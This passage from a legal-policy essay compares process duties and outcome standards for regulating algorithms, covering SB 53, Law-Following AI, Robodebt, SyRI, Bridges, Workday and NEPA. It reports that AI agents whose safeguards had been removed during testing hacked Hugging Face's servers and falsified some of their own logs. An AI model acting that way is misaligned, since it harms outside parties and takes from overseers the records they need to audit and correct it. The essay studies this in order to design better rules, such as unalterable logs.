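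OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An audit requirement would be an obvious addition. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity from 26 June, although it had noticed irregularities in May.

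### Agents that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to act illegally, even when their users want them to, and that the law place duties on the agents themselves. Agents would then be legal actors with duties but not necessarily rights. The proposal focuses on core rules, such as those in criminal and constitutional law.

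Employees may refuse an illegal order because they fear prison or think it wrong. An AI agent that does whatever it is told has neither reason to refuse, so it would help its user break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them, because officials' refusal to carry out illegal orders has been a check on rulers. Suing the user afterwards may not be enough if the harm is very large or the user cannot pay. Earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into computer code, but current models can read the statutes as written.

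The rule would be an outcome standard for the agent if applied to the Medicare portal. Unauthorised access is illegal, so an agent that gained it would have broken its duty, whatever OpenAI had written in its framework.

Many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI agent. Courts could infer it from the agent's actions and written reasoning, as they infer a person's intentions from conduct, but the written reasoning may not be a reliable account of why the agent acted. Laws may also conflict when an agent runs on a server in one country, works for a client in a second and uses a website in a third. Limiting an agent's duty to obey the law to serious crimes that most countries recognise would avoid many of these conflicts. It would not deal with oppressive laws, and a dictatorship would benefit from agents that never help dissidents break them.

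The hardest objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will obey. Developers also remove safeguards when they test what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. A duty that lapsed during tests would not have covered that attack. Testing could continue under a duty that still applied, because a model can attack a practice system that belongs to the tester without committing a crime. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

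A regulator would also need to know what the agent did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own logs, so a rule about agents' conduct would probably need to come with a procedural duty on the developer to keep records that its agents cannot alter.

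## How the cases compare: what a court could see, decide and order

The ten disputes in this table ended very differently, partly because courts and regulators could see such different things.

| Case | Form of duty | What a court or regulator could inspect | Decision or order | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Living Fund | Process | Ministers' briefing papers | Judges quashed the closure in 2013 and upheld the same decision in 2014 | The fund closed |
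| South Wales facial recognition | Process, plus a need for clear published rules | Policies and assessments, but no error rates by group | Declaration of three breaches | Nobody learned whether that version of the software was biased |
| Police custody photo searches | Process; section 19 also available | A laboratory's error rates, public since December 2025 | No ruling; the police went back to the lower threshold | Higher error rates for Asian and Black people |
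| DWP's advances model | Process; section 19 also available | Ratios that DWP calculated itself | No ruling | More checks on honest foreign nationals, on the latest published figures |
| SyRI | Close to an outcome standard, since the state had to justify the intrusion | The legislation, but not the risk model | The provisions had no binding effect | People SyRI had scored never learned whether it treated them fairly |
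| Smart Check | The city's own standard of certainty that the model did not discriminate | The city's tests, which journalists also analysed | The city ended the project | Caseworkers with biases of their own took over again |
| Robodebt | Outcome | Payslips and bank records | Court orders against averaging, refunds and two settlements | Some frightened people got nothing |
| *Ewert* | Mixed | The prison service's record of research it never finished | Declaration | Nobody knows whether his scores were right |
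| *Mobley v. Workday* | Outcome | Reports on Workday's own staff, but not its bias tests or its customers' applications | No decision on discrimination yet | Rejected applicants have no remedy so far |
| OpenAI's agents under SB 53 | Process | Published frameworks, and reports of incidents that meet the threshold | No ruling; California sued under older laws | SB 53 offers victims such as Hugging Face no compensation |

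### When missing information hurt the system's user

Missing information counted against whichever side the law required to investigate, justify itself or prove an effect. South Wales Police and the Canadian prison service lost because they had not investigated. The Dutch state lost because it had to justify SyRI and would not show the judges how it worked. Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had to prove an effect and lacked the evidence.

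The burden of proof therefore mattered more than how opaque the system was. It also affects what an organisation gains by testing for bias.

| What the organisation did | Duty to investigate and consider | Outcome standard |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Probably a breach, as in South Wales | Hard to prove, because nobody has the figures |
| Tested, found a gap and carried on | Probably lawful if it weighed the gap properly | Easier to prove, and the organisation must justify the gap |

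An organisation that faces only an outcome standard has a reason not to test, and a process duty alone lets it test, record the result and carry on as before. A claimant who can bring both kinds of claim can avoid both problems if she can get the test results. The applicants suing Workday could not get them, because the company's lawyers had directed its testing.

### Which duties survived an update

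Updates affect claims for past harm the least. A person injured by defective software can still sue under the EU's Product Liability Directive after the company replaces the software, and a section 19 claim also remains possible if the records still exist.

Other duties end once a document is produced. New York City only requires a bias audit to be less than a year old, so a supplier can change the software between audits. DWP's 2025 assessment described a model that the department then set out to retrain. The equality duty falls somewhere between these duties and continuing ones, since it continues after the first decision but claimants normally have to challenge a particular decision.

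Requiring a new test whenever a company retrains a model or moves a threshold would help, but it would not have caught the reversed bias in Amsterdam, where the applicants apparently changed while the software stayed the same. The AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale would cover this kind of change, but it will not apply before December 2027.

### Who got money, a new decision or nothing

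Only the victims of Robodebt received compensation on any scale, though Shaun Thompson received a payment when he settled with London's police. Thompson and the Robodebt victims could point to a specific mistake about themselves, which people whom a model picks out for extra checks usually cannot do.

Users of the Independent Living Fund got a new decision with the same outcome as the old one. Visa applicants were promised a redesigned process. Edward Bridges and Jeffrey Ewert got court declarations, while people wrongly flagged by the custody photo searches or DWP's model have received nothing.

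Remedies that applied to everyone affected often included no compensation. The SyRI ruling covered nearly all Dutch residents but compensated none of them. Australian tribunals cancelled individual debts for years while the department kept sending letters. The Robodebt class action provided both broad coverage and compensation, but the judge approved the first settlement almost six years after the scheme began.

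### When to require a plan and when a result

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a way to choose between these forms of duty. A rule can prescribe a technology, require a result, or require a company to plan how it will control a risk, which is a process duty. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, it should consider requiring a result. If it cannot, but companies have similar operations and stable technology, it can prescribe the technology. Planning duties make most sense when the harm is hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly. The paper's examples include food processing and chemical plants, where inspectors cannot see most of the risks.

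Robodebt fits the case for requiring a result, because a payslip is easy to check. The most capable AI models fit the case for planning, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe and the technology changes within months. The custody photo searches fit less well, because the police have mainly process duties even though a laboratory could measure the searches' errors and an outcome standard looks feasible. Smart Check raises a difficulty that the framework leaves out. Amsterdam could measure wrongful flags in four ways, and the government would have had to decide which one mattered before it could require a result.

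A planning duty can also discourage planning if the government enforces only the plans that companies choose to make. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it on average. But there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $2 million precaution that benefits only the public and that the regulator would force the company to take. Planning then loses the company $100,000 on average, so it would rather not plan.

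The law must therefore also require planning and let regulators see the data behind the plans. SB 53 requires developers to make a plan and follow it, but they still have a reason to leave expensive promises out. Penalties must also be large enough to deter violations. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that its main duties cover.

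Sometimes requiring a plan is enough. Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. In a survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects, presumably because many also saved money. Police chiefs had no such incentive, since the higher threshold gave them fewer leads.

### Suing afterwards or checking beforehand

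The law can regulate a risk in advance or make companies pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each approach costs to administer.

Developers usually know more than regulators about their systems, which favours liability, but the other considerations can outweigh this. Suppose a company with €10 million has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 billion of harm (the figures are invented). The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the company expects to pay only €10,000 a year because it cannot pay more than it has. Liability alone gives it no reason to spend €50,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged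 more for riskier systems. But the Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warns that legal uncertainty about AI can make suitable insurance hard to get. People who suffer harm may then have to rely on the state or go without help.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters most for DWP's model and the custody photo searches, because people rarely learn that a system picked them out. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that negligence is less expensive to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm, whereas regulators must check it whether or not harm occurs. This saves money only if the people harmed find out and sue. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) concludes that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough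 alone and that using both is generally better. The EU's combination of the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive is consistent with this, but the Directive does not cover discrimination, the harm in most of these cases.

### How organisations can game each form

An organisation can meet a process duty on paper. American food safety rules require processors to identify hazards and write plans to control them. Coglianese and Lazer report that inspectors visited fish processors only once a year. About half the time, the product line they chose to inspect was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

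Government inspectors were always on site at meat plants, but they could not judge whether a plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan. An AI regulator working at that speed would be reviewing plans for models that companies had already replaced several times.

A company can game an outcome standard in a different way, by tuning its system to the measure. The hiring software in the earlier example selects 30% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose the employer lowers the pass mark so that 60% of white applicants get through. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 50% of Black applicants will get through as well, and the ratio rises to 0.83. The employer then interviews only the highest scorers on this longer list, who are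 the same people as before. An auditor who sees only the first stage would pass the software, even though nobody's chance of a job has changed.

Regulators can make both tricks harder by combining procedural duties with outcome standards. The US Department of Agriculture added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules for meat, so producers could not use a good plan to excuse contaminated products. Testing a few samples could not replace the plans, because contamination varies within a batch and some meat has to ship before the results arrive. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department had no power to impose its *Salmonella* limit.

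### Half a century of environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act is a long-running example of a pure process duty. Since 1970 it has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department warned that the local mule deer herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated 15%. An appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to limit the damage, but the Supreme Court held that it only had to discuss ways of doing so. The service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, because the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed" decisions, not "unwise" ones.

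The justices nevertheless thought the procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". The judges in *Bridges* made a similar prediction about the equality duty. *Robertson* also gives a better reason to value an assessment, which is that publishing it alerts others who can act. The county, for example, could protect the deer by limiting building on their winter range. The police's laboratory findings could not prompt the data protection regulator to act for over a year, because it had not seen them.

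The Act can also require an agency to add to its study when significant new information emerges. In a companion case about a dam in Oregon, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' reasons for not adding to its study after a new soil survey. An agency deciding whether its own study is out of date has an obvious interest in the answer, as DWP does.

In 2025 the Court went further in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) reports that an appeals court had set aside the railway's approval. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court held that the agency was owed "substantial" deference and did not have to study separate projects upstream and downstream, such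 as oil wells and refineries. It called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* (2025) notes that a court need not always set an approval aside while an agency repairs a faulty study. Section 31(2A) can similarly deny English claimants a remedy.

Two lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property rights, defend the ruling in the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). They argue that lower courts had enforced a procedural duty so strictly that the Act often stopped projects. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, criticises the Court for suddenly treating sweeping deference as a "bedrock principle". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure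 Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or invented a new one.

Both sides' arguments imply that the strength of a process duty depends on how strictly courts review compliance with it. Under the equality duty, a thin bias assessment may fail if judges follow Mrs Justice Andrews's approach in *Aspinall*, but will probably pass if they ask only whether the authority was irrational.

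### Lord Sales's proposals for reviewing algorithms

In a 2019 lecture published on the UK Supreme Court's website, Lord Sales, a justice of the court, proposed several ways for English law to deal with automated decisions. Departments would assess a program's impact before using it. An expert commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists would examine important systems, with confidential access to commercial code, and a court could ask it for a neutral report instead of hearing rival experts. He also wanted each system's results reviewed after a set period.

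He raised objections himself. Developers work all over the world, so the commission might struggle to find the systems that matter, and might have to test private ones after release. The work would be expensive, though he thought the risks justified the cost. One group of experts would also be watching another, a problem he hoped to reduce by making the commission's work as open as possible.

The cases also suggest that code was rarely the main evidence. In South Wales and Amsterdam, the important facts were the error rates for each group, which reading the code would not have revealed. The commission would therefore need to run systems on real data.

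Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, went further and suggested that if a public body cannot explain how a system made or contributed to a decision, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to take it again. This would give public bodies a strong reason to avoid opaque systems, but it would also favour simple systems over accurate ones. The presumption would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging, because any official could have explained it.

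Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, proposes something milder and does not repeat the presumption. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, the public body might have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case, because it has the information. DWP's figures on foreign nationals might count as such a sign, but before DWP published them, a claimant would have had little to point to. Sales would help by applying the duty of candour before a claim begins and by extending the three-month time limit more readily, which would help anyone challenging the police's return to the lower threshold.

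He also suggests that the *Tameside* duty of inquiry could require a public body to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses to use. If judges accepted this, some of what *Bridges* requires could survive a repeal of section 149.

Sales is wary of letting judges review a whole system by its error statistics. In *A* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in "a material and identifiable number of cases", and warned that courts are poorly equipped for statistical exercises. An English equivalent of Robodebt would probably fail that test, because an average alone could not prove a debt. Face matching with a known gap in error rates might pass, because the police policy tells officers to check every match.

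Sales wants orders that do justice to the claimant without scrapping an expensive system that generally works, and that give the public body time to correct it. English judges can already do this by postponing a quashing order. It is harder to decide what a court should do about people the system treated wrongly before anyone sued. Sales acknowledges that there may be many of them but leaves the question open. Australia's government reopened the old cases after Robodebt, at great cost.
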